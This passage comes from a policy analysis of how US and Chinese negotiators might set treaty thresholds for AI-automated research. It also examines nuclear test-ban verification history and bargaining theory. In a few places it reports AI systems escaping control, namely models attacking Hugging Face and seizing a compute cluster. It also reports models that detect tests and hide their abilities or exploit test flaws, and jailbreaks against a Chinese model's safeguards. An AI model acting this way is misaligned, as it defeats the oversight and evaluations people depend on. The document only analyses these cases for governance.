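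All of these differences arise because each state is bound only when it crosses the trigger itself. If the first crossing by either state bound both, the choice between the two triggers would hardly matter.

### The speed-up of research

An acceleration trigger compares the pace of AI progress with the pace it would have had without help from AI. Nobody can observe that second pace, so evaluators have to infer it from an earlier trend. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes two sets of test results that disagreed in August. Anthropic's tests showed its models on a new, steeper trend line, while independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up.

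A company that wanted to avoid the trigger could credit its progress to extra staff or chips, or argue for a baseline from a year when progress was already fast. Even honest drafters could change which country the trigger binds first by changing one phrase. A country that is closing the gap is by definition improving faster than the leader, as Chinese models seem to have done on the British hacking tests. A trigger based only on the pace of improvement could therefore bind China first, but one that counted only the speed-up due to AI would probably bind the United States first, because its companies have automated more of their research.

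Anthropic's safety policy already applies a threshold of this kind to the company, which meets it by observing or expecting a large enough AI-driven speed-up in progress. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." METR's outside assessment of the company had come out five days earlier.

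The word "expected" makes a trigger fire sooner, which addresses the concern that an acceleration might be under way before anyone could measure it, but it also lets whoever makes the forecast decide when the trigger fires. Anthropic's chief executive has argued publicly for slowing down, so the company had less reason than most to put off the finding, and a competitor with the same data might have reached the opposite one. If a treaty had used Anthropic's wording under separate activation, a single company's forecast would have brought the United States under limits in November, while a Chinese laboratory that kept its forecasts to itself would have gone on working. An expectation clause therefore favors the more secretive country unless a third party makes the forecasts for both.

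The Institute for Progress proposes setting thresholds on activities instead. The US government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and how much of each is too much. If a threshold were crossed, the government would consider moving computing power and staff from those activities to serving customers and building applications, or to making AI research safer and society harder to harm. The think tank wants CAISI to write the guidelines, including how much human oversight each activity needs. It gives no numbers, and it does not think today's automation justifies such a shift.

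It does list quantities that could supply numbers, including the ratio of computing power a company uses on AI-designed experiments to what it uses on human-designed ones, how often a person reviews or intervenes in each type of task, and how far internal models outperform public ones. The ratio is attractive because it comes from a company's own records and does not depend on scale. A Chinese laboratory with a tenth of an American rival's chips could have the same ratio, so the two countries might cross a threshold much closer together in time than under any measure of total compute. But the ratio would be easy to falsify, since a researcher who approved an AI's design with one click could log it as her own.

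The Institute for Progress suggests that concrete thresholds might let people who disagree about the danger reach a compromise. That may work between two camps in one country, but rival states also care which of them will cross a threshold first. The institute's own criteria rule out policies that systematically disadvantage more cautious countries, and an acceleration trigger under separate activation would come close to doing that. The institute also advises developing the guidelines jointly with China through the new AI dialogue, which would at least let Beijing influence which activities count.

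### Serious incidents

Governments could also agree on an incident trigger, which would fire when an AI system escaped its developer's control or did a specified amount of harm. It would need no forecast and no estimate of the other side's ability. The incidents on record so far have involved American companies. Besides attacking Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's models took over one of the company's own computing clusters. Anthropic and the British institute reported similar but less serious incidents.

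Organizations published those reports voluntarily. According to the Institute for Progress, neither of the two main state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress that month, would require companies to report critical incidents within 72 hours. If only one country had such a law, an incident trigger would penalize that country for reporting its incidents. In any country, a company that expected a report to shut down its research would have a strong motive to call the event a malfunction.

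Another American bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, has wording that comes closer to automated research. It would require a company to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, the "ability to materially accelerate or automate" the development of advanced AI, even if no damage had occurred. This is in effect a capability trigger based on what a model does in the laboratory instead of in a test, and it would bind American companies first for the same reasons.

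A trigger that covered misuse as well as loss of control could reverse the order and bind China first. When a criminal in one country runs a model that a company in another has published, the drafters have to decide which country the incident counts against. If it counts against the developer's country, countries whose companies publish open weights carry the most risk, and the strongest of those companies are Chinese. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Zhipu's model between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but Epoch AI also found the model dangerous when skilled people use it. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases,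 for about $1,000 each.

### Open-weight release and copying

A release trigger would fire when a company published the weights of a model above a set level of ability. On Raschka's figures, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Such a trigger would therefore bind China about three months before the United States. The companies with the strongest American models might never set it off, because they do not publish those models' weights. Fasano and colleagues compare the hacking ability of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, with that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April and gave only to selected defenders. A release trigger set at that level would not have fired for Mythos Preview, but would have fired for GLM-5.3 five months later.

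A Chinese company could avoid a trigger based on releasing model weights by selling access to a model without publishing its weights, or by publishing a weaker version. Either choice would largely serve the trigger's purpose by keeping the strongest models out of anonymous hands. But release has little to do with automated research. Publishing a model lets others use it in their own research, but a company that publishes nothing can automate all of its work without reaching the threshold. China's delegation could fairly object that the clause now targeted Chinese business strategy instead of automated research.

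It would be even harder to persuade Beijing to accept a copying trigger, which would fire when a laboratory distilled a rival's model without permission or stole its weights. The White House and Anthropic have both accused Chinese companies of distillation. A laboratory could hide distillation by buying the model's answers through intermediaries, and some copying happens by accident because the internet text that developers train on includes a lot of AI output. The evidence would usually be in the copied company's records, so American companies would be supplying the proof against their Chinese competitors. Chinese state media have already objected to safety boundaries that American companies help to define.

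If a ban on copying worked, Chinese models would improve more slowly and reach any test threshold later. The United States would keep a longer lead, but under separate activation it would also spend more months as the only country under limits. American negotiators who object to being bound alone should consider this before asking for a copying ban and a test trigger in the same package.

### The objection that AI has no naval tonnage

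The think tank R Street Institute doubts that any of these measures could support a treaty. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, written before the May summit, recalls that five powers limited their battleships by tonnage in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The paper argues that AI offers "no equivalent of naval tonnage," that counting a model's parameters reveals little about its ability, and that a research program obeying a treaty looks the same as one violating it. It therefore recommends talking to China without signing anything binding.

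The remark about parameters doesn't apply to the proposals in circulation, which count FLOP, chips or test results. A better version of the objection is that total compute is a poor guide to what a rival's AI can do. China is about two years behind by total compute but three months behind by Raschka's test scores. This supports the objection even though copying explains part of the difference and national totals are not the same as single training runs.

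Tonnage was a poor guide too, since two battleships of equal weight could differ in guns, armor and speed. But it was useful because all five navies could count it the same way and nobody could build a battleship in secret. Of the seven AI measures, total compute comes closest to meeting those two conditions, because large data centers are hard to hide, although a third of China's chips may have been smuggled in. The speed-up of research is furthest from meeting them. The AI Futures Project would go further still and limit danger itself, for instance by requiring companies to keep the risk of an existential catastrophe below 1 percent a month. It concedes that such a rule depends on the judgment of assessors, whom companies would press for lenient findings. Washington and Beijing would also have to agree on the assessors.

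R Street's two historical cases support different conclusions. Japan withdrew openly from the naval treaties in 1934, after they had seemed to work for about a decade, and a better unit of measurement would not have kept it in. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the stronger warning. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history, which the countries that complied did not detect. Automated research inside a private laboratory is more like that program than like a shipyard. This is a good reason to refuse a trigger that relies only on the company's own tests, but a weaker reason to refuse one that also counts something visible from outside.

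When a clause uses two measures, much of the bargain depends on whether "or" or "and" joins them. Suppose the thresholds are 10²⁸ FLOP and 160 hours, as in the example, and its original assumptions hold. If the limits begin when a country crosses either threshold, the leader stops after about 8 months and the follower after about 13. If they begin only when it has crossed both, the leader stops after about 9 months and the follower after about 20, so "and" gives the leader one more month and the follower seven more.

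## Estimate how far the other side has got

Whichever measure the two states choose, each has to estimate where its rival stands on it before it can tell what it would give up by accepting a threshold. American negotiators learn about Chinese progress mainly by running Chinese models, and Chinese negotiators learn about American progress mainly by reading what American companies write. Both kinds of evidence are weakest on companies' unreleased models and the work their staff hand over to them, which matter most to a trigger for automated research.

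### What tests of Chinese models show

The leading Chinese companies publish their weights, so an American evaluator can run their models without asking permission. CAISI did this on rented chips, using tests it had fixed in advance, and estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results put the model only about two months behind. Much of the disagreement came from the choice of tests, so the same weights could produce estimates six months apart without anyone cheating. V4 Pro scored 44 percent on a private test of translating programs between languages, against 60 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, yet it beat Opus on all three mathematics tests. CAISI also acknowledges that its scores on a standard coding test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because it gives models different instructions and a different computing budget.

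Assessments of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July disagreed more sharply. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Six days later, the British and American institutes published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Both results could be right, because popularity and hacking skill are different things. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the weak hacking result.

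The institutes called their work preliminary, and their samples were small. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. If its true chance of success is one in ten, all ten attempts would fail about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰), and the evaluators would then have reported that K3 could not complete the attack. A clause that fires when a model "can" complete a task therefore needs to state how many attempts the model gets and how many must succeed.

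Models also behave differently when they recognize a test. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported in June that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that a later version of DeepSeek's model also did this on some tests, and that it tended to search for the answers or exploit flaws in the test environment. A model that recognizes a test may hide what it can do, while one that finds the answers will score too high, so an evaluator can't be sure whether a score is too low or too high.

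That assessment also contains one of the few public tests of a Chinese model on something close to automated research. Concordia AI found that the model had limited ability to improve itself. DeepSeek paid for the work but had no say in the findings. However, Concordia AI tested a released model through its public interface, so the results don't cover stronger models that DeepSeek may not have released, or how its engineers use them.

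Chinese companies publish little that would fill this gap. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading companies had released since 2021. It could match published safety results to 31 of them, and only nine had results at or before launch. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, cites a more favorable count by Concordia AI, in which five of ten leading developers reported safety results with at least one release over the past year. The two counts are compatible because one report is enough to put a developer among Concordia AI's five, and SemiAnalysis included years when hardly anyone published such results.

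Neither count includes tests that companies keep private. CAICT, a state-linked research institute in Beijing, regularly tests Chinese models and has found serious risks, but it withholds the model names for most of the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

Washington could also lose its best way of estimating Chinese progress, which is to download China's open-weight models. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) describes meetings in July at which Chinese officials discussed licensing advanced models, possibly including those with open weights. China has since introduced export controls on AI, although a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* says they are "not the end of open weight". An American delegation that plans to check a threshold by downloading Chinese models should decide how it would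 check the threshold without them.

### What Chinese analysts can see

American companies keep the weights of their best models private but write more about them than Chinese companies do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on information sharing in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Zhipu and Alibaba a D, and DeepSeek a D−. Some American companies also scored low, with Meta at D+ and Elon Musk's xAI at D, so an analyst in Beijing may know as little about xAI as one in Washington knows about Alibaba.

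The Beijing analyst can read Anthropic's own figures for the share of research that AI performs, METR's outside estimate of the company's acceleration, and the securities filing in which Anthropic declared that its own threshold had been met. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) appeared with a note that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly fear that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. American analysts have much less of this kind of information about DeepSeek or Moonshot. Either side could easily mistake this difference in available information for a difference in progress.

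Testing American models is harder for China, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed in June. Even with access, Chinese evaluators would face safeguards that refuse dangerous requests. UK AISI and CAISI had those safeguards switched off in the American models they compared with K3, to measure the most the models could do. A Chinese team running the same tests on the public versions would get more refusals and probably underestimate American ability. The two governments could then honestly report different scores for the same model.

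### Chips, buildings and informants

Analysts can estimate a data center's power supply and how many chips it could hold from satellite images, which show its size and cooling equipment. Customs records show chip shipments but miss smuggled ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centers. Advanced chips are easier to track because few factories make them. Data centers may become harder to spot as developers learn to spread one training run across many sites, each of which can look ordinary from above.

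A state can use chip counts and images to estimate the most research a rival can run, but not to tell whether people or AI systems choose the experiments, because a rack of chips looks the same either way.

People inside the laboratories know how far automation has got. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to work for a wide range of claims, including claims about how a company develops its models. Spies can get the same information, but a government could hardly present an agent's proof that a laboratory had automated its experiments without exposing the agent. A state can therefore use secret intelligence to decide which threshold to ask for, but the intelligence is of little use in convincing a rival that the rival has crossed one. Leaks may also become rarer in China, where officials have discussed making the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offense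 under the National Security Law.

### A numerical limit seen from far away

The United States and the Soviet Union spent 14 years arguing over a limit on nuclear tests that each had to check with imperfect instruments. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed on 3 July 1974, prohibited underground tests with an explosive yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

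van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, recount how the two sides arrived at the number. The head of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Overnight, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150, and Henry Kissinger raised the offer before the Soviets had replied. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of the three levels. The two writers think 150 won because it disturbed the American weapons program least. It also removed a possible Soviet advantage, since large explosions in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas and the Soviet Union had a remote Arctic site.

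American analysts estimated the yields of Soviet nuclear tests by averaging the strength of the seismic waves at many stations to get a magnitude, then converting it into a yield with a formula based on explosions of known size. Those explosions had taken place in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the wave. The rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, absorbs much less, so the same bomb produced a larger signal there.

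American scientists had seen this problem at home. In 1965 they exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

The treaty required each side to give the other the yields of two past tests for every geologically distinct area, which would have let the other side correct its formula. Some senators held back from approving the treaty because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately, but the data that would have improved the measurements was not due until ratification. The two sides exchanged the data in June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect.

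### A legal test that looks like a breach

Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give published formulas for the two sites. If *m* is the magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons, then

$$m_{\text{Semipalatinsk}} = 4.45 + 0.75\,\log_{10} Y \qquad\qquad m_{\text{Nevada}} = 3.92 + 0.81\,\log_{10} Y$$

A Soviet test at Semipalatinsk of exactly 150 kilotons, the legal limit, has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or 6.08. An analyst who uses the Nevada formula solves 6.08 = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y* and gets 467 kilotons, more than three times the limit. With that formula, every Soviet test above 44 kilotons looks like a violation. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) has a different pair of formulas, which give about 420 kilotons for the same test. The constants the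 American government used were secret, so these figures show the size of the effect but do not reproduce any official estimate.

Once the treaty took effect in 1976, the Air Force office that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet explosions well over the limit. In 1977 its scientific panel conceded that the formula needed a correction, but it recommended only about half of what the data supported, to be sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. In the example, the two sites differ by 0.4 units of magnitude at 150 kilotons. With half of that subtracted, a 150-kiloton Soviet test would still be read as about 265 kilotons.

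From 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as established and used them to argue against entering arms control agreements without ironclad verification. Seismologists disputed the accusations. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, a study of the larger Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982, confirmed a large bias between the American and Soviet test sites. Evernden and Marsh's *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987) attributed the false charges to a failure to account for geology.

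van der Vink and Paine conclude that the results for all the Soviet tests lay within the scatter one would expect if none had exceeded 150 kilotons. They were not neutral, since Paine worked for an advocacy group and van der Vink had directed a congressional study of the question, but the other seismologists' work supports them on the geology.

Officials also misused the random error. They described American estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, which meant that 95 percent of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. Even with a perfect correction for geology, half the readings of a test at the 150-kiloton limit would be above it. Pentagon witnesses instead told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. A 300-kiloton test had less than a one in 40 chance of giving so low a reading, and a country that cheated could not count on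 the error being in its favor. In 1988 the director of the arms control agency went further. Asked why he considered violations likely, he replied that the United States could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt.

### The joint experiment of 1988

President Ronald Reagan wanted a method that measured yield at the test site. In CORRTEX, technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. Near 150 kilotons, a one-meter error in the distance between cable and bomb changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

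In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear tests. At the American test, in Nevada, CORRTEX measured 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent treaty violation by the United States. The State Department declared that the test conformed to the treaty. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations, the kind of instrument American officials had dismissed, had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield.

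The experiment led to ratification on 11 December 1990, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017). The new verification protocol provided for data exchanges and for seismic monitoring of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the long delay in ratification had less to do with measurement than with a dispute in Washington over whether to limit testing at all. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, seven weeks before ratification.

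### Calibrate before choosing the number

The comparison with nuclear testing makes automated research look easier to monitor than it is, because a nuclear explosion sends out a signal that no government can switch off and automated research sends out none. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), the study that van der Vink directed, separates three tasks for a monitoring network: detecting an event, identifying it as a nuclear explosion, and estimating its size. For large explosions, only the size was in dispute, but an outsider may not know that automated research is happening at all.

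Where a measurement is possible, the two governments should calibrate it before they discuss a threshold. Open-weight models are an easy place to start, because both sides already have them. CAISI and a Chinese institute could each run the same tests on the same two models, say Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, and compare scores. Any large difference in scores would come from the testers' methods, such as the instructions or the amount of computing power they used, and they could correct for it. CAISI has done this on a small scale, by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its own setup. Closed models are harder and would come later, since a company has to prove a score without exposing its secrets.

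Calibration should come before bargaining over the threshold because, once a number has been proposed, each side knows which correction would help it. But calibration can also be used to stall. A former Pentagon official said that some of his colleagues had valued CORRTEX experiments because they used up time that might have gone into a complete test ban. The two governments should therefore set a date for ending calibration and starting to bargain.

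They should also write the error margin into the text. Combining independent methods shrinks it. If each of *Z* methods is accurate to within a factor *K*, their average is accurate to within

$$F = K^{1/\sqrt{Z}}$$

The table applies this to the earlier example of a test trigger at 160 hours, with each test accurate to within a factor of two and horizons doubling every 3.6 months.

| Independent tests | Error factor | Ambiguous readings (hours) | Time to grow through that range (months) |
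|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 80 to 320 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 98 to 261 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 107 to 239 | 4.2 |

A factor of two is optimistic. METR's uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 13 months of progress at the present pace. The formula also assumes that the tests' errors are independent. If a model recognizes all three tests and deliberately underperforms on each, the average is as misleading as any single result.

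Finally, negotiators have to decide what happens when a reading falls in the ambiguous range. Suppose the threshold is 160 hours and there is one test, with a margin of error of a factor of two. If the trigger fires only when the reading is clearly above the threshold, at 320 hours, it will fire about 3.6 months late on average. If it fires as soon as a crossing is possible, at 80 hours, it will fire about 3.6 months early. The state being measured will prefer the late rule, and its rival the early one. Negotiators can compromise by using the best estimate, or they can require a second test by an agreed method within a few weeks and let that result decide.

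Whatever safety margin the states choose should appear in the rule. The Air Force panel put its margin into the estimate instead, and for the next decade officials treated that margin as evidence of cheating.

The 1974 agreement did allow for doubt through what American officials called the "whoops" clause, which excused one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. This suited explosions, which are over in an instant. But a model that accidentally crosses a threshold stays in the laboratory and can go on doing research, so an AI version of the clause would have to specify what the company must do with the model while the two sides work out whether the breach was real.

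## Make offers when neither side knows the other's position

Careful testing narrows a government's estimate of its rival's progress to a range. Tests also can't show what the rival would accept, which depends on how it rates its own chances and how much it fears the technology. Negotiators have to make offers anyway. Bargaining theory explains why talks fail when some deal would have left both sides better off, and what makes failure less likely, though it won't give negotiators the right number.

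### The range of deals both sides prefer

War destroys things, so two states should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why they sometimes don't. In his example, two states have to divide $100. They can instead fight a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31. This set of deals is the bargaining range. If state A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost the two states *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as shares of the prize, then A's share *x* can lie anywhere in

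$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B$$

The range is as wide as the two costs added together, so a worse alternative leaves more room for a deal.

If talks about a trigger fail, the race usually continues, which costs both countries money and exposes them to the risk that someone builds a system nobody can control. An agreement would divide the burden of the limits between them through the level of the threshold and any compensation for accepting it. Negotiators can adjust both in small steps, which helps because an issue with only two possible outcomes may have none that both sides can accept.

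Overconfidence can hide the range. If each state in the example were sure of winning, each would value war at $80, and no division of $100 gives both $80. The same deadlock could arise if an American official believes that chips will decide the race and a Chinese official believes that better algorithms will. Fearon argues that fully rational states with the same information would agree on the odds, so a disagreement must come from something only one of them knows. He sets aside cases where analysts read the same evidence differently because it is complicated. Those cases are hard to set aside with AI, since DeepSeek placed a model two months behind and CAISI placed the same model eight months behind.

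### Why neither side can simply say where it stands

Fearon shows why governments can't find the bargaining range just by telling each other what they know. If state A demands less whenever state B says it would fight, B will say so whether or not it is true, and A learns nothing. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg."

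States also hide strength. In 1904 Russian leaders expected to beat Japan easily and refused to make real concessions. Japan's army chief thought his side had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. He had better intelligence on the Russians and knew how far his own army had improved, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced that improvement.

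The follower in an AI race can gain by overstating or understating its progress. In talks over a freeze with compensation, a follower that is close behind can ask for more, because it gives up a real chance of overtaking. So a follower that is far behind has reason to claim it is close. But looking strong invites new restrictions, such as tighter export controls or a harder crackdown on copying, so a follower that is close may prefer to look weak. An American analyst who hears a Chinese claim of weakness or strength can't tell which motive produced it.

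The leader also has reasons to mislead. It may hide how much it wants a freeze, because a rival that knew would demand more in return. It may exaggerate its lead to persuade the follower that waiting is hopeless, or understate how far its laboratories have automated research to avoid setting off a trigger. American officials who want money for American laboratories have a motive to describe China as close behind, which strengthens China's bargaining position. Bessent's remark that the United States can't pause because China won't may be sincere or a bargaining position, and Chinese negotiators have to allow for both.

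A signal is informative only if a bluffer would lose too much by sending it. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilizing troops, and making public promises that would embarrass a leader who broke them. The nearest equivalent in AI is releasing a strong model, since a company can't publish weights it doesn't have. A release shows only the minimum a country can do, though, and not how much more it has kept back. Inspection would reveal more, but it would also expose secrets. Signals that are hard to fake can also be dangerous. A government that told its companies to speed up to prove it could do without a deal would add to the risk the deal was meant to reduce.

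### What to offer a rival that may be close behind

Suppose the leader would give up to 7 units of compensation for a freeze. A follower that is close behind needs at least 6 units to accept, and one that is far behind needs at least 2. The leader thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the follower is close behind.

If the leader offers 6, the follower accepts in either case and the leader gains 1 for certain. If the leader offers 2, it gains 5 when the follower is far behind and nothing when the follower is close, which is 5 × 0.6 = 3 on average. An offer in between, such as 4, gives up more than 2 does, but still only a follower that is far behind would accept it. A leader that wants the best average result therefore offers 2 and gets no deal 40 percent of the time, although a deal was possible in every case.

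More generally, let the freeze be worth *V*, let the two kinds of follower need *H* and *L*, and let *q* be the chance that the follower is close. The low offer pays when

$$(1-q)(V-L) > V-H, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q < \frac{H-L}{V-L} = \frac{6-2}{7-2} = 0.8$$

The leader bids low whenever it puts the chance that the follower is "close" below 80 percent. Even at 79 percent it bids low, and the bid fails about four times in five. The high offer would raise the two countries' average combined gain from 3 to 3.4. But most of that gain would go to a follower that was only pretending to be close, so the leader prefers to risk the low offer.

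The calculation assumes that the leader makes only one offer. If the follower expects to be offered 6 after refusing 2, it will refuse 2 even when it is far behind. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) describes the general result, known as the Coase conjecture. If one side makes all the offers, only the other side has a secret, both know that a deal would benefit them both, and both lose almost nothing by waiting, they should agree almost at once, in this example on an offer near 6. With another Trump–Xi meeting planned for this month, an American threat never to make a better offer would be hard to believe.

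A follower far behind the leader might demand larger concessions than a close one, because a freeze would lock in its disadvantage. The same calculation would apply with the two types swapped, but a follower would then gain by looking weak. Before making an offer, the leader should work out which type would demand more.

### Deals that no procedure can rescue

In the example, a mediator with the final say could set the price at 6.5 and get a deal every time, because everyone knows that 7 is more than 6. In real negotiations, the leader's value is also secret, and a government that doubts the danger might put it near zero, in which case no deal is possible.

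In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied a seller who owns an object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows only its own valuation, and the possible valuations overlap, so neither can be sure that a sale would benefit both. They proved that no procedure, including haggling, sealed bids or a neutral broker, can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more, unless an outsider pays a subsidy or someone forces the parties to take part. In trigger talks, the follower is the seller, and it sells its consent to the limits.

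They illustrate the result with a procedure that Chatterjee and Samuelson had studied. Both sides write down a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. If each side's valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, a seller who values the object at *s* does best to ask for ⅔*s* + 2.5, and a buyer who values it at *b* does best to offer ⅔*b* + 0.83. With the earlier numbers, a close follower that needs 6 asks for 6.5, but a leader that values the freeze at 7 offers only 5.5, so the talks fail. If the follower needs 2, it asks for 3.8, and they settle at about 4.7.

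Under this procedure the two sides trade only if the gain is at least 2.5, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other procedure does better on average. As a result, 44 percent of worthwhile deals fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the two sides lose only 16 percent of the total possible gain. In practice, two governments may fail to agree on a trigger that only just suits them both. Negotiators in that position would do better to make the package more valuable than to keep refining its price.

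The theorem can fail when valuations take only a few values. If the seller's is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, found that a single fixed price secures at least half of the possible gains when the seller's median valuation is below the buyer's. On the scale from 0 to 10, a fixed price of 5 secures 75 percent of the possible gains, compared with 84 percent under the best procedure. Neither side has a reason to lie about its valuation, since each can only accept or refuse the price. Experts from both countries could draft a single package for the two governments to accept or reject whole, which would work in roughly the same way.

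Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop another of the theorem's assumptions, that a unit of money matters equally to a party however much it already has. Some buyers and sellers can then trade efficiently, provided their private information doesn't affect their preferences too strongly. Private information about a rival's AI progress probably affects states' preferences too strongly for this result to apply.

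### Why a lasting deal takes longer

In Fearon's 1998 paper, states first bargain over which of several possible agreements to adopt, and then each decides whether to keep it. A state will keep the agreement if the other side would soon notice a breach and the state cares enough about the future for retaliation to deter it. Earlier writers had concluded that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time. Fearon found that the same expectation makes them slower to agree, because better terms are worth more to a state that will live with them for decades.

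In his model there are two possible agreements, each side prefers a different one, and both lose something for as long as neither gives way. Take the yearly benefit of cooperation as 1. Let *d* be the difference between the better and the worse terms, *c*₁ and *c*₂ what each side loses per year without an agreement, and *r* the rate at which both discount future gains. The expected wait in years is

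$$T = \frac{d}{r\,(1 + c_1 + c_2 - d)}$$

The table takes *d* as 1, the largest it can be.

| Yearly discount rate | Yearly loss to each side without a deal | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1 year |
| 5% | 5 | 2 years |
| 20% | 5 | 6 months |
| 10% | 10 | 6 months |
| 10% | 2 | 2.5 years |

These are the slowest outcomes the model allows, and in others one side may give way at the start. But at the present rate of doubling, METR's time horizon grows about tenfold in a year, so if talks took that long, the leader would pass the 160-hour trigger in the earlier example before anyone had signed it.

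Fearon applies the model to the early Cold War. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output forever, and that the United States held a bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished." Fearon reads this as a decision to bear the costs of the arms race until the other side gave way. An American official today could make the same argument about chips, since the United States holds about seven times China's share of the world's AI computing power. That argument leaves out the risk that the race causes a disaster while the United States waits.

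The model predicts that states that expect to be unable to check an agreement will talk about how to check it, sign something vague, or not bargain at all. The US–China dialogue, whose task is to "exchange views," fits that prediction, although most negotiations begin this way. Washington and Moscow spent six years negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests, and stalled largely over how many inspections the Soviets would allow on their territory. In 1963 they settled for banning the tests that each could detect from outside.

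Deadlines can end a standoff if the parties believe in them. In the Kennedy Round trade talks, the key concessions came just before 15 May 1967, because the US president's authority from Congress to make a deal was about to run out. Earlier deadlines that the negotiators set themselves had almost no effect. A summit date is closer to a self-imposed deadline, since presidents can always schedule another summit.

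The weakest assumption in Fearon's model is that only two agreements are possible. He concedes that when states can offer compromises, it is unclear in theory whether a long future still delays agreement. Some versions predict immediate agreement, and others predict a standoff in which each side waits to show that it is strong. Negotiators can more safely infer that a short agreement is easier to reach. If a threshold lapses after two years unless both sides renew it, each has less reason to fight over the wording. The drawback is that they must then negotiate again, when the leader may be much further ahead and more willing to let the agreement lapse.

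### Agreeing before anyone knows who will be ahead

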